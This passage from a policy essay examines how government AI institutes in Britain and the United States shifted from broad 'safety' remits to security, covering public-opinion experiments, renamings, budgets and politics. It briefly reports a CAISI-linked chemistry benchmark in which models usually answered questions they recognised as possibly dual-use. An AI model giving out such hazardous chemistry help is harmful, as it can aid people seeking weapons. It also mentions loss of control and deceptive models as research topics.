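One result fits the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. That is reassuring, but the third experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out that the earlier drop came from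 them.

In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among their most pressing concerns, even after they had read about existential harms.

The experiments measured how people felt shortly after reading a few headlines. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, while a ministry with a fixed budget has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers it an open question whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. DAIR's complaint was partly about regulators, so the experiments address only part of it.

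Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, provide more direct evidence that breadth wins support. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and their message testing found that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. This is useful to campaigners, but they can talk about jobs whether or not alignment researchers study them, and Christiano would object to using concern about such issues to gain support for research on deceptive models.

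Broad language can also help organisations work together. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", meaning an idea loose enough for different groups to share without agreeing on a definition. The Biden administration's executive order on AI used "safety" for matters as different as civil rights, disruption to work and biosecurity. The drawback, according to Wang, is that people who fear China and people who fear extinction can both support limits on chip exports as a safety measure without having to discuss whether rising tension with China might itself make a catastrophe more likely.

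### From safety to security in Britain

When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for testing: dual-use capabilities, effects on society, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included discrimination, privacy and trust in democracy. The institute might also build tools for governance, including ways for more people to have a say in how developers train models. These plans covered the telephone company's problems fairly well, except for effects on work, which were not a testing priority.

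In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks and gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It also kept its work on loss of control, and Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the country could not ignore risks from "the models themselves".

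Kyle also said the new name reflected what the institute's staff had always focused on. That may be true of how they spent their time, but the 2023 plan included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and in 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced it was hiring a research director for its work on societal impacts.

The government didn't abandon the subject of bias altogether. Kyle assigned it to other parts of his department, in particular the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination. This is the division view in practice, and it has the usual weakness at the handover, because a scheme that supports new solutions doesn't replace the institute's ability to test advanced models before their release. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes objections from Michael Birtwistle of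 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society.

In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. This is hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which bias was one of people's main worries. However, people may expect a specialised institute to work on something other than what worries them most. Kyle's better reason was that AI systems had clearly improved over the previous 18 months at the abilities that matter most for national security.

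The institute has done well since its renaming. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave it £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year and plans to give it £60 million a year until 2030. The department considers this enough to maintain the institute's current operations, although inflation will reduce what the money buys. The budget has a single line for the institute, so it doesn't show how much each kind of research receives. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, up from 23 in early 2024, and has tested over 30 models. The renaming can't explain much of this growth, since the institute was already planning to expand quickly in 2024.

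### The American institute

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. CAISI would make voluntary testing agreements with companies and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

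In other ways its remit became broader. Lutnick also told it to assess how the United States was doing against its competitors, look for hidden malicious behaviour in rival countries' AI systems, and help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, which is trade policy. The administration removed some political tasks from a technical body and added others it preferred.

Much of the testing continued. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credited the survival of the core mission to support from both parties. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In October, Scale AI published a test, developed with CAISI, of 600 chemistry questions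 that could serve harmless or harmful ends. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models usually answered a question even when they recognised it might be dual-use.

CAISI had a narrower remit by 2026, but this did not protect it from politics. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. It also had little influence when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month, though CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier.

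By November it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent head. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared this would let politicians alter or soften the centre's findings, while others hoped it would bring the centre more money.

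The centre could use the money. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) notes that Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency. A temporary loan raised the total to about $15 million. The think tank IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's own AI plan, but the administration requested $27 million for 2027. AP puts the centre's funding at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and Transformer at a little over a sixth, probably because Transformer counts the loan.

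### Bias, money and the White House

Krueger's explanation fits some of this. The British government named only bias and freedom of speech as subjects its institute would not focus on, and Lutnick's complaint about censorship sounds like the attack on "woke" safety that Krueger describes. Both governments also left the word "safety" out of the new names.

But Lutnick objected to regulation as well as censorship, and his objection to regulation would have applied equally to an institute devoted entirely to preventing extinction. CAISI's worst year also came after it had narrowed its remit. Transformer's account suggests more ordinary causes: a small budget, rivalry among the president's advisers, a grudge against one company, and the lack of any legal duty for government or industry to listen to the centre.

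The comparison with Britain supports the same conclusion. Both institutes shifted their focus to security within four months of each other, but only the American one then lost its director and its freedom to publish. The British institute also lacks the power to regulate, but it has several years of planned funding and close ties to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

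The institutes do not seem to have lost support because of their breadth, either. A Conservative government founded the British one with its broad remit. In the United States, a Senate committee approved an earlier version of a bill on AI standards and testing in 2024, before the renaming. Two Democrats and two Republicans reintroduced it in February 2026 with provisions to put CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could benefit from more resources, FedScoop (2026) reports. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The centre has had supporters in both parties under both names, but so far they have not been able to get it much money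 or independence.

Breadth may matter more for which work a government cuts first. When British priorities changed, the institute dropped its work on bias but kept its work on loss of control. Ministers can't change a research agenda written at a university, but the people who work on it need grants. The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for subjects such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. A researcher who wants to study how a model treats minority applicants would probably have to seek funding elsewhere.
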